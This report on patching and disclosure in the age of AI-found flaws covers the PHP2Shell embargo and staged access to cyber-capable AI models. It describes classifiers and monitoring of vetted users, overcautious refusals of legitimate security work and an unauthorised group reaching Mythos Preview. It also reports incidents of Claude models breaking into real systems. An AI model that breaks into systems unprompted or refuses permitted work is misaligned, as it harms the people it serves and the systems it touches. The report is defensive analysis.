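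Replacing a method for secure communication takes much longer than patching a mistake in one library, because the machines at both ends must support the same method. A hospital can add the new method to its image archive in an afternoon, but the archive has to keep accepting the old one until every scanner, clinic and supplier that connects to it has changed too. If the hospital replaces a tenth of its connected devices each year, replacing them all will take ten years.

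Some devices also use the old method to check their own updates. If attackers learned to defeat that check, they could pass off harmful software as a genuine update, and the owner could no longer trust normal updates to deliver the repair. Replacing the method late also carries a risk that patching late doesn't, because someone may already have copied encrypted records and be waiting for a way to read them, and no later update can protect those copies.

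The work therefore has to start before there is a known attack. An organisation first needs a list of where it uses each method, including inside products it bought. It can then begin with long-lived secrets and equipment it won't replace for years, and require the new methods in anything it buys.

### Small utilities and hospitals

Small organisations also run systems that are hard to patch, but they lack the staff to manage them. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make trailing-edge organisations like these worth attacking, and the number of schools among the August victims fits that prediction.

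The amount of urgent patching is sometimes manageable. In Verizon's study, the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025, up from 11. One person could read 16 notices in a year, but would find it much harder to track down every affected machine, get the supplier's permission to update it and arrange a time when the clinic can do without it.

A small clinic can avoid some of this work by renting software that a supplier runs and patches centrally. The supplier can then protect a thousand clinics in one night, but one mistake can also expose or disconnect them all. Renting therefore suits email and appointment booking better than equipment that must work during an internet outage.

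### Protection before the patch

Operators can make a flaw harder to reach, or limit what an attacker gains from it, without changing the vulnerable software. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), Symantec researcher Dick O'Brien says companies should assume that attackers will exploit them. Symantec sells such protections, but Mandiant gives similar advice, and some of the most useful steps need no new product.

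Separating networks limits where an intruder can go. The hospital in the Fernzip example could put its imaging system on a network that accepts connections only from scanners and the computers doctors use to view scans. A harmful file might still get in through one of those devices, but the attacker couldn't easily move on to the pharmacy or backup systems. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) recommends isolating internet-facing web servers. It also recommends keeping backup systems off the company's normal login system, because ransomware groups now try to destroy backups before demanding payment.

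Filtering can block an attack before it reaches the flaw. Few hospitals need the file format that the volunteer added to Fernzip in 2011, so the hospital could reject those files at its email server within hours of the advisory. A filter that recognises only one known exploit is weaker, because a model can quickly write a different exploit. Carlini and colleagues argue more generally that defences which work by making an attack tedious may lose much of their value, since models can carry out the tedious steps, while hard barriers should remain effective.

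Strong login security blocks another common way into systems, though it wouldn't stop the Fernzip attack. Rapid7 found that 43.9% of the incidents it handled in 2025 began with a valid account that had no multi-factor authentication. Mandiant attributed only 9% of its cases to stolen credentials and 32% to exploits. The two companies' figures probably differ because they have different clients and categorize incidents differently. Criminals also phone help desks and persuade staff to reset multi-factor authentication, so training those staff matters as much as the technology.

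Monitoring gives defenders a chance to stop an attack after the break-in, but they have less time than they used to. In 2025 the median delay before one criminal group handed a compromised network to another was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. An alarm that nobody reads until the next morning is of little use against such groups. Spies tend to stay in a network much longer. Mandiant found that intrusions involving one stealthy program lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. It recommends keeping logs for longer and watching network traffic around routers and similar devices, which usually can't run security software.

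All of these protections need upkeep, because someone will eventually connect a new machine to the wrong network or make an exception in a filter for an important customer. The protections work best as a temporary defence for ordinary machines until those are patched, but they may be the only defence the pump controller or the abandoned router has for years.

### Updates that cause the outage

Faster patching also gives people less time to notice a faulty update like CrowdStrike's in 2024. If a hospital installs every update within an hour, its computers could stop working because of a mistake that a day of testing would have caught.

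Staged installation removes much of this risk and adds little delay. A hospital with 1,000 machines could update 50 of the less important ones, wait a day and then update the rest. A faulty patch would stop 50 machines instead of 1,000, and the other 950 would be exposed for one extra day, compared with the 42-day average in the example. Operators could patch much faster without giving up testing, because most of the delay they could safely remove comes from finding machines and waiting for approval.

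How long to wait before installing a patch also depends on what would happen if the patch failed. An office laptop can usually take an urgent patch the same day, because its user can switch to another laptop if the update fails. A bad update to a patient monitor may be as dangerous as an attack, so it makes sense to isolate the monitor from the network first, test the patch on a spare, and install it when no patient is attached.

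## How secret flaws are disclosed: the PHP emergency of October 2026

For ten weeks in 2026, a growing group of maintainers, researchers and companies knew about two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Almost none of the people who ran those websites knew about them, so they couldn't patch or isolate their machines in response. The effort to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready is the fullest public test so far of how well defenders can coordinate.

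### Two years without a fix

In 2024 PHP had its first external security audit in years, a two-month review by the security company Quarkslab, paid for by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the budget limited the audit to the most critical parts of the code. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer saw the first signs of a deeper problem in how PHP manages memory. The team could imagine an attack based on it, but nobody found a way to carry one out, and flaws with a clear impact seemed more urgent.

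In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, explains why no fix followed. PHP's security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing outside programmers to change many add-ons. The team decided by consensus, and its members feared releasing the wrong fix. Few developers knew that part of PHP well enough to help, and they had other duties, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure", and the team has started to allow majority decisions.

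Putting other work first looks worse now than it did in 2024. A team with little time often ranks a flaw by whether anyone knows how to exploit it, which made sense when writing exploits took rare skill. Many projects probably have similar lists of worrying bugs that nobody knew how to exploit, and a model that writes exploits well could turn some of them into emergencies.

### Ten weeks of secret work

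On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet. Calif soon emailed Volker Dusch, the Foundation's AI security engineer, to ask for an urgent meeting. Dusch told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that the company already had a small exploit running. Calif made its formal report on 11 August. It had found a way to take over a server using the problem PHP's developers had noticed in 2024.

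OpenAI says Calif used its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI's researchers reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and reported further ways to attack it on 18 September. The cloud security company Wiz found both flaws independently and sent its report on 24 August.

*AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) called this one of AI's most consequential security discoveries to date. But a person had seen the cause of one of the two flaws two years earlier, and AI's main contribution to that one was the exploit. Wiz's researchers similarly say that the attack needed a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that AI models made it much easier (quoted in Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*).

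From 11 August the fix became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, and they eventually worked around the clock, including weekends. They also had many other reports to handle. Daubois (2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*) counts 15 flaws that the team published between 1 July and mid-October and 106 reports that it closed, mostly because they were duplicates, didn't describe a vulnerability or couldn't be reproduced. The team used Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI service, to check exploits and group reports with the same cause, but a person made every decision.

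The Foundation had little money for this work. Its director told Reuters that it had one full-time staff member, and that the number of contributors had stayed about the same while reports increased. A grant from Alpha-Omega, which the PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May, helped it set up a team for security across the PHP ecosystem. The Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the fix full time. The emergency was a good argument for more funding, but Daubois couldn't mention it when appealing for sponsors on 14 October, a week before the patch, because it was still secret. The Foundation could make that argument only afterwards, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure*.

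### Who knew, and when

The PHP maintainers led the repair and the release. OpenAI says it led the wider coalition, which included Wiz and Cloudflare. Wiz helped measure how many systems were at risk, and Cloudflare prepared to block attacks on the websites it serves. The group also alerted CISA, the US National Cyber Director's office, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and foreign partners. By October, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member.

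| Who | What they knew, and when | Time before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| PHP's security team | Early signs in 2024, a working attack on 11 August | 71 days |
| Calif and OpenAI | A working attack or its cause by 11 August | 71 days |
| Wiz | Further ways to attack by 24 August | 58 days |
| Chainguard, which sells secured open-source software | A hint on 16 October, full details on 17 October | 4 days |
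| The public | Notice of an urgent update on 20 October | Less than a day |

The plan was to first warn the companies that run the most servers (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). One large host can protect thousands of websites in a night, so this order protects the most people for each organisation that learns the secret. But it leaves out anyone who runs their own server. Wiz says there are millions of these servers, and nobody could have warned all their owners privately.

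### The last two days

PHP had planned to publish on 22 October, but the CVE numbers of the two flaws began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user later admitted to breaking the embargo and said they hadn't known about any restriction.

Calif also made a mistake by publishing a video of its exploit working against several targets (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Calif deleted the video, but copies kept circulating, and the Foundation says the video sped up other people's attempts to write an exploit. The Foundation checked several exploits posted that evening and found that none worked.

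The PHP team brought the release forward by a day. In a public notice, it told users to prepare for two critical fixes at 14:00 UTC the next day, and said it might release them sooner if details leaked or attacks began (quoted in Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). It couldn't release the fixes immediately because distributors were still preparing the ready-to-install packages they make from PHP's source code.

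On 21 October, in UTC:

- At 03:02 Cloudflare turned on filters that block attacks on the two flaws.
- At 07:41 Chainguard broke the embargo and published repaired versions of PHP.
- At 08:36 GreyNoise saw the first scan for the flaws on its sensors.
- At 13:40 the PHP team released the official patches.

Despite months of private preparation, the day was confusing for most operators. They had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Some of those packages came from a single volunteer, Ondřej Surý, whose work features in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Node.js, which also runs many websites, had scheduled a security release for the same day.

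An EU agency warned that some websites might need to go offline, and CISA later called for immediate patching. The flaws did harm by leading companies and governments to take down hundreds of sites, many as a precaution before the patches came out.

Jason Koebler of 404 Media used the name "Black October" in an article about PHP2Shell and how quickly AI now finds flaws in old and new software. Defenders had more than PHP to deal with in October, when Krebs also reported that Microsoft had patched more than 1,400 flaws.

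### Whether attackers got there first

OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Amazon says someone tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches came out (Arghire 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

Amazon's evidence suggests that somebody outside the embargo probably knew about the flaws while almost every server was still unprotected. It doesn't show that attackers found them first, because Calif had reported its attack 67 days before the first attempt that Amazon saw. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. The timing fits a leak, since the attempt came late in the embargo, when many organisations knew. But Chainguard found the problem in one night after a hint, so independent discovery is plausible too. The attempt could also have come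 from a researcher testing the exploit on servers that turned out to be Amazon's decoys.

OpenAI's claim is still hard to confirm. Every version of PHP since 5.4, released in 2012, had the flaws, and the zero-days in RAND's collection stayed secret for almost seven years on average. A spy who used one of the PHP flaws sparingly might never have touched one of Amazon's decoys, though nobody has published evidence of such an attack.

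Some other apparent contradictions come from loose use of the word "exploitation". On 21 October Krebs wrote that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, while the Foundation said it had seen no working exploit. Greig calls what Cloudflare saw "attempts", and InfoQ uses the same word for Amazon's finding. An attempt shows that someone knows about a flaw, or thinks they do, but it may fail.

### The damage by the end of October

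Attempts to exploit the PHP flaws rose quickly after the patches came out. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts them in the millions. But *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers had only "limited success" in the first days.

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. By 28 October, the company's sensors had recorded 209,276 attempts and 414 attacking addresses. Only one address had succeeded, breaking into vulnerable GreyNoise sensors twice on 28 October, almost a week after the patches. CISA had added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October, so it presumably had evidence of successful attacks elsewhere.

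The most serious known case also became public on 28 October. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had attacked targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out. One break-in reached a network linked to the US government. Like the hospital's imaging system in the Fernzip example, firewalls often contain software, such as PHP, that their owners never chose and can't update themselves.

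There was still no wave of mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Whittaker credits the embargo, which "largely held", but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, is more critical, calling the process a model in some ways but saying it broke down at the critical moment. Their judgements differ mainly because Krazit wrote on the day the patches came out and Whittaker nine days later, when the expected attacks had not come.

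It's hard to tell how much preparation limited the attacks and how much the difficulty of writing an exploit did. GreyNoise's decoys would probably have recorded the same attacks even if large hosts and Cloudflare hadn't prepared, because the decoys were vulnerable either way. The long wait for a successful attack on them therefore suggests that most attackers couldn't write a working exploit. Chainguard says it built one with little effort using a frontier model, but attackers in October had no downloadable model known to match Mythos Preview, because Moonshot didn't publish the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November. Attackers might do much better against the next flaw of this kind.

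Many servers will stay vulnerable for a long time. A VirusTotal analysis cited by Greig found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, reported a version that the PHP project no longer supports, and only 85,000 were on the latest release available before the emergency. The October patches cover only version 8.2 and later. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get a patch. This estimate is not directly comparable with VirusTotal's 15%, which is a minimum and counts something different. On 30 October, Whittaker still described a lot of the internet as vulnerable.

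### Chainguard's six hours

The sharpest dispute was over Chainguard's early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out both sides. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that one of the original researchers told the company on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw with its own tools and an AI model given a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities. It got the full details the next day and helped test the fixes.

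Lorenc gives three reasons for releasing early: Chainguard had found and exploited the flaw easily, a lot of information was already public, and other vendors had seen attacks. He adds that disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of attacks, and that anyone could download the repaired versions.

Adermann replies that vendors had reported only probes and attempts to exploit the flaws, with no confirmed success. He also says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Both accounts could be true if Lorenc's message reached other vendors but not PHP's maintainers.

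Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that no embargo would last if probing justified ending it, because somebody is always probing. That is true of ordinary scanning, but an attempt to exploit a specific unpublished flaw shows that the flaw is no longer secret. Amazon's finding supports Lorenc on that point.

Chainguard's early release was still a poor response. It let attackers look for the flaw by comparing the repaired version with an old one, while other PHP users had no fix to install. Cloudflare had started protecting its customers nearly five hours earlier without giving anyone the repaired program. The PHP team had publicly said it might release the fix early, and Lorenc could have pressed it to do so for everybody. There is no public evidence that Chainguard's release led to a break-in. GreyNoise saw its first scan 55 minutes after the release, but the CVE numbers and Calif's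 video had been circulating since the day before and could also have prompted it.

### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the patches, OpenAI proposed a plan for future flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also have AI models look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
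2. Affected organisations get time to prepare. For example, a distributor can adapt the fix to an older version, and a security firm can write filters.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping operators install it.

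An organisation's place in the queue depends on how many others it protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment, and the maintainers have the final say. Each participant gets only what it needs, which might be signs of an attack to look for in its logs or, in some cases, a working exploit. The group reconsiders the date if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, a public code change reveals it or the repair stalls.

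This order is sensible, and the PHP disclosure followed most of it. But the plan relies on every participant keeping its promise. Chainguard had joined only four days before the patch, and the PHP team could not stop it from releasing early. Maintainers could exclude such a company from the next embargo, but that would also leave its customers unprepared. Stricter rules about who may end an embargo, and on what evidence, would at least have settled whether probing was enough to justify ending this one.

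The number of flaws is a larger problem. OpenAI says it has already found several other significant vulnerabilities and expects such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". If each response takes 71 days, as PHP's did, ten flaws a year would mean about two responses in progress at any time, and a hundred would mean about 19. Each response might involve dozens of companies and several governments. Lorenc says Chainguard has been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. Most of these presumably need far less coordination than PHP did, but the same engineers have to read them.

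OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for help with unresolved questions, including how long secrecy should last, how to balance early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to fix versions that no longer get updates. It has also asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to repair their own machines after losing administrative access to them.

### When a rumour is enough

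An embargo used to protect a flaw's technical details even when people knew that a serious PHP update was coming, because an expert would need weeks or months to find the flaw. In August 2026, Madhavapeddy showed that a rumour can now be enough for an AI agent to find a flaw.

Chainguard's discovery is another example of this. Calif's audit took 12 days to produce its report, while Chainguard needed one night after being told only that something was coming in PHP. The comparison isn't exact, since Chainguard may have used a newer model and had its own tools. But a hint like this saves a lot of work, because the searcher knows which program to search and that it contains a serious flaw, so it's worth continuing after the first few attempts fail.

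PHP's public notice on 20 October gave everyone that same hint. It named the software and called both flaws critical less than a day before the patches came out. The notice gave operators time to call in staff and schedule an update, but an attacker with a good model could use that time too. Projects could avoid giving such hints by publishing all their security fixes on fixed dates. Operators would then know when to be ready, and attackers couldn't tell from the date whether the next batch contained an emergency.

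### Who bears the risk

PHP's embargo ended within the usual 90 days, but it would have exceeded the shorter deadlines that start in 2027. Under Project Zero's 60-day rule, the finder would have published the flaw on 10 October. Under Anthropic's rule for critical flaws, the date would have been 10 September, or 24 September with an extension, unless Anthropic had negotiated more time for software this hard to update. The fixes were still being tested on 17 October, so publishing at any of these deadlines could have exposed most of the web with no patch available.

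The case for shorter deadlines is that they force a decision. From 2024 until August 2026, PHP's developers knew about the underlying problem but had no deadline, partly because no outside finder was waiting to publish it. They then produced a fix in ten weeks. Much of that urgency came from the working exploit, but a deadline in 2024 might have ended the argument over which drawback to accept. The policy OpenAI introduced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) has no fixed deadline, so it puts less pressure on a team that can't agree.

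Telling more organisations early helps smaller hosts, but each one might leak the secret. If every organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance that none of them leaks is 95% with 10 organisations and 61% with 100. Suppose the ten largest hosts run 40% of websites, and the next 90 run another 20%. If a leak ruined all the preparation, telling only the largest ten would protect 38% of websites on average, and telling all 100 would protect 36%.

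These numbers are invented, and a leak isn't always disastrous. The PHP leak came two days before the planned date, when the fix existed and many large hosts were ready, so defenders lost only one day. The same leak in August would have exposed the flaw weeks before there was a fix. This strongly supports telling a small group first and widening it only near the end, as in OpenAI's fourth stage. Smaller hosts would get days of notice instead of months, but that may be enough time to test a finished package.

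Releasing a patch as soon as it exists works best for software that updates itself, such as a web browser, because most users get the fix within days. Many servers get PHP through distributors like the ones Surý packages for, so releasing the patched source code immediately would mostly have helped attackers and the few operators able to build PHP themselves. Immediate release becomes the better choice once attackers are breaking in, because secrecy then mainly keeps the victims from defending themselves.

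| Approach | Who gains most | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Long secrecy in a small group | Customers of large hosts | People who run their own servers, if attackers learn of the flaw |
| Shorter secrecy | People whom attackers would otherwise have hit in secret | Users of software that takes long to fix |
| Wider early notice | Customers of smaller hosts and distributors | Everyone outside the group, if someone leaks |
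| Immediate release of the patch | People who can update at once | People waiting for a distributor, host or supplier |

These choices do little for people running a version of PHP older than 8.2. Publication puts their sites at risk, and they get no patch from the PHP project however long the flaw is kept secret. Filters like Cloudflare's can protect sites that already use the service, and some distributors adapt fixes for old versions. An embargo helps these site owners only if somebody uses the time to prepare that protection, so maintainers should include the distributors that support old versions among the first they tell.

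## Who should have access to the strongest models

Whenever an AI developer finishes a model that can find thousands of software flaws, it must decide whom to trust with it, much as PHP's maintainers had to decide whom to trust with two secret flaws. Since April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have both used staged access, giving a model's strongest cyber abilities to vetted defenders before, or instead of, everyone else. At first they disagreed about how many defenders to let in, but by October their programmes looked much alike.

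### The choices open to a developer

A developer can first give access to a small group of vetted defenders. This suits shared software because when the makers of operating systems and browsers fix their products, billions of people benefit without using the model. Limiting access also reduces the chance of a leak. When Anthropic added partners to Project Glasswing in June, it estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

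OpenAI argues for wider access, with identity checks and safeguards, in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), its plan for "democratizing" cyber defence. The company says that criminals already get real help from ordinary models and won't wait for better ones, so developers should equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. Wider access also helps with problems that software makers can't fix, such as a forgotten account on a water utility's network, which only the utility can find.

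General release would let anyone use the full model through the developer's service without applying or waiting. The developer could still close the accounts of people it caught misusing the model. The history of fuzzers supports this option, though fuzzers, unlike these models, can't write exploits.

Publishing a model's parameters helps people who can't or won't depend on an American company. A hospital could run the model on its own computers without sending its code abroad. Nobody could take the model away, even if a government made the developer suspend it, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. But the developer would also have no way to cut off criminals who use it.

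The best option depends mainly on what attackers already have. Restricting a model does the most good while attackers have nothing similar and defenders are still removing the flaws it can find. Once criminals can download an equally good model, the restriction mostly inconveniences defenders. A developer could therefore reasonably give access to a small group first and widen it as the model ages, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

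### From 50 organisations to three tiers

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American technology companies, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. After an initial free period, they and the other early participants would pay Anthropic $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models of this class more widely. It tested them on Opus 4.7 later in April.

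About 150 organisations from more than 15 countries joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June, including power, water and healthcare providers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, but said neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

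A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 passed some risky cybersecurity and biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. A product manager at Anthropic said the company was being deliberately conservative and accepted that this would divert some legitimate security work too. Existing users of Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

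In August Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code without giving them direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers could receive findings and suggested patches but couldn't ask the model for an exploit.

Google has taken a similar approach with its own security agents. Its staff run Big Sleep, which looks for flaws, and CodeMender, which repairs them, and send the reports and patches to other projects. This leaves little room for misuse, but Google decides which outside projects to search, and a defender with an unusual problem can't use the agents on it.

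Anthropic's access programme, the Cyber Verification Program, has had three tiers since October. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, triage | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
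| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic is moving the Glasswing members into this tier. Every tier prohibits extortion, physical damage, and attacks that destroy data on a large scale or knock services offline.

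### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started with wider access and later added stricter limits for its strongest models. Under its April plan, users had to pass tougher checks to use more powerful or more permissive models. By June, OpenAI had agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. It also let security companies build GPT-5.5 into their products, so their customers could benefit without using the model directly.

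In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as finding flaws and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds more advanced defensive work and authorised attacks. Individuals can apply for Blue. For each application, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others.

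Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its Astra model because it reached what the company classes as critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In April, four months before the delay, OpenAI had argued against confining such models to a few chosen partners.

The two companies' tests suggest that their lower tiers allow little more offensive work than their public models do. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports what happened when Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same 50 cyber tasks with different levels of access:

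| Access to Opus 5.5 | Tasks that the safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 |
| Red Team Access | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. OpenAI found a similar divide when it tested how often its models answered sensitive cyber requests. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* gives a rate of 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, about 2% for the Daybreak Blue version and 57.3% for the older, specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber.

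These tasks were presumably mostly offensive, so the lower tiers may still be useful for defence. But the results make it very important who gets the upper tier, because a criminal who gets hold of a Red Team account has a model about as capable as one with no safeguards.

### Sorting good requests from bad ones

One layer of the safeguards is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It checks each request and can block it before the model answers. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, says Anthropic blocks requests with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It says Anthropic also blocks dual-use requests, which could help attackers or defenders, but verified defenders can get an exemption.

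Dual-use requests are hard to sort because the text may not show who is asking or why. Fernzip's maintainer might ask for a working exploit to check that a reported flaw is real, and a criminal who had just read the patch could send an identical request. Checking the maintainer's identity helps, but a real professional can still attack a system without permission. For Red Team Access, Anthropic therefore also asks an organisation's own testers to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

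Most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be legitimate if attackers send only a small share of the total. Suppose users send a million security requests a day, and one in a thousand is malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others would stop 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its blocks would be mistakes. If verified defenders sent 80% of the legitimate requests and were exempt from the classifier, the number of mistakes would fall to 9,990.

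Developers also monitor what verified users do. Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data, and its staff can review activity that automated systems flag. OpenAI's plan includes cutting a suspicious user's quota, asking for proof of identity again or removing access. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without the usual filters.

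A bank has good reason to object to having its conversations with a model stored, since they could contain details of its unpatched flaws. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system Anthropic has proposed, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage that they control. That would reduce the privacy risk but could make it harder for Anthropic to investigate a customer that was the attacker.

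### Blocked defenders and uninvited users

Safeguards have blocked work that seems harmless. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (April 2026) described asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in new settings for git, a tool for tracking changes to code. It refused because the request appeared to break its usage policy. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026) was similarly blocked while researching a worm that targeted Claude Code.

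Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from several companies' models. Two anecdotes and a general report can't show how much legitimate work the safeguards stop, and Anthropic's 50-task test doesn't measure that either. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work" and warns that even approved users may run into mistaken blocks. Ordinary users can still ask for code reviews, patches and help finding flaws in their own source code.

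Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. A decision on Red Team Access is meant to take two weeks and has been taking longer, while the attacker in the August case first broke in four days after disclosure. Security teams that may need the higher tier should apply before an emergency.

Vetting failed on the first day of Glasswing. Members of a private online chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report retold in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location partly from information in an earlier leak. They reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, but they still had access when the news came out about two weeks later. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that the intrusion affected its core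 systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also took the incident as a sign that China already had the model, which is a guess. The 75-user limit and background checks that Anthropic now requires for Red Team Access address the problem of too many insiders, but they would have done less to prevent this leak, which came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

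The public has little evidence of how often vetted users misuse their access, because developers hold most of the records. Misuse of public models is better documented. For example, the attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 used Claude before the company added its real-time cyber classifiers. Vetting users also doesn't stop models from misbehaving on their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, tested without cyber safeguards, broke into real systems.

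### Private companies as gatekeepers

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers". Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and a company that got it could find flaws and build products in ways its competitors couldn't match. The public had no say in which organisations got access.

Anthropic has since explained some of its reasons for turning organisations down. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says Anthropic considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are sensible but leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the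 application goes to Anthropic again.

The best defence of letting Anthropic decide who gets access is that somebody has to, and in April only Anthropic could do it quickly. That defence gets weaker as the programme becomes permanent. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run such work. In October Anthropic still made the decisions itself, with the US government involved in the top tier. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must therefore pass a review in which the US government takes part. An independent body could at least hear appeals, even if developers kept making the first decision.

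The companies also profit from selective access. Axios pointed out that it lets them sell their most powerful models while appearing responsible, when both were considering a stock market listing. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But OpenAI's later decision to delay Astra suggests that the danger was at least partly real, and Anthropic probably gave up revenue by not selling Mythos Preview to everyone.

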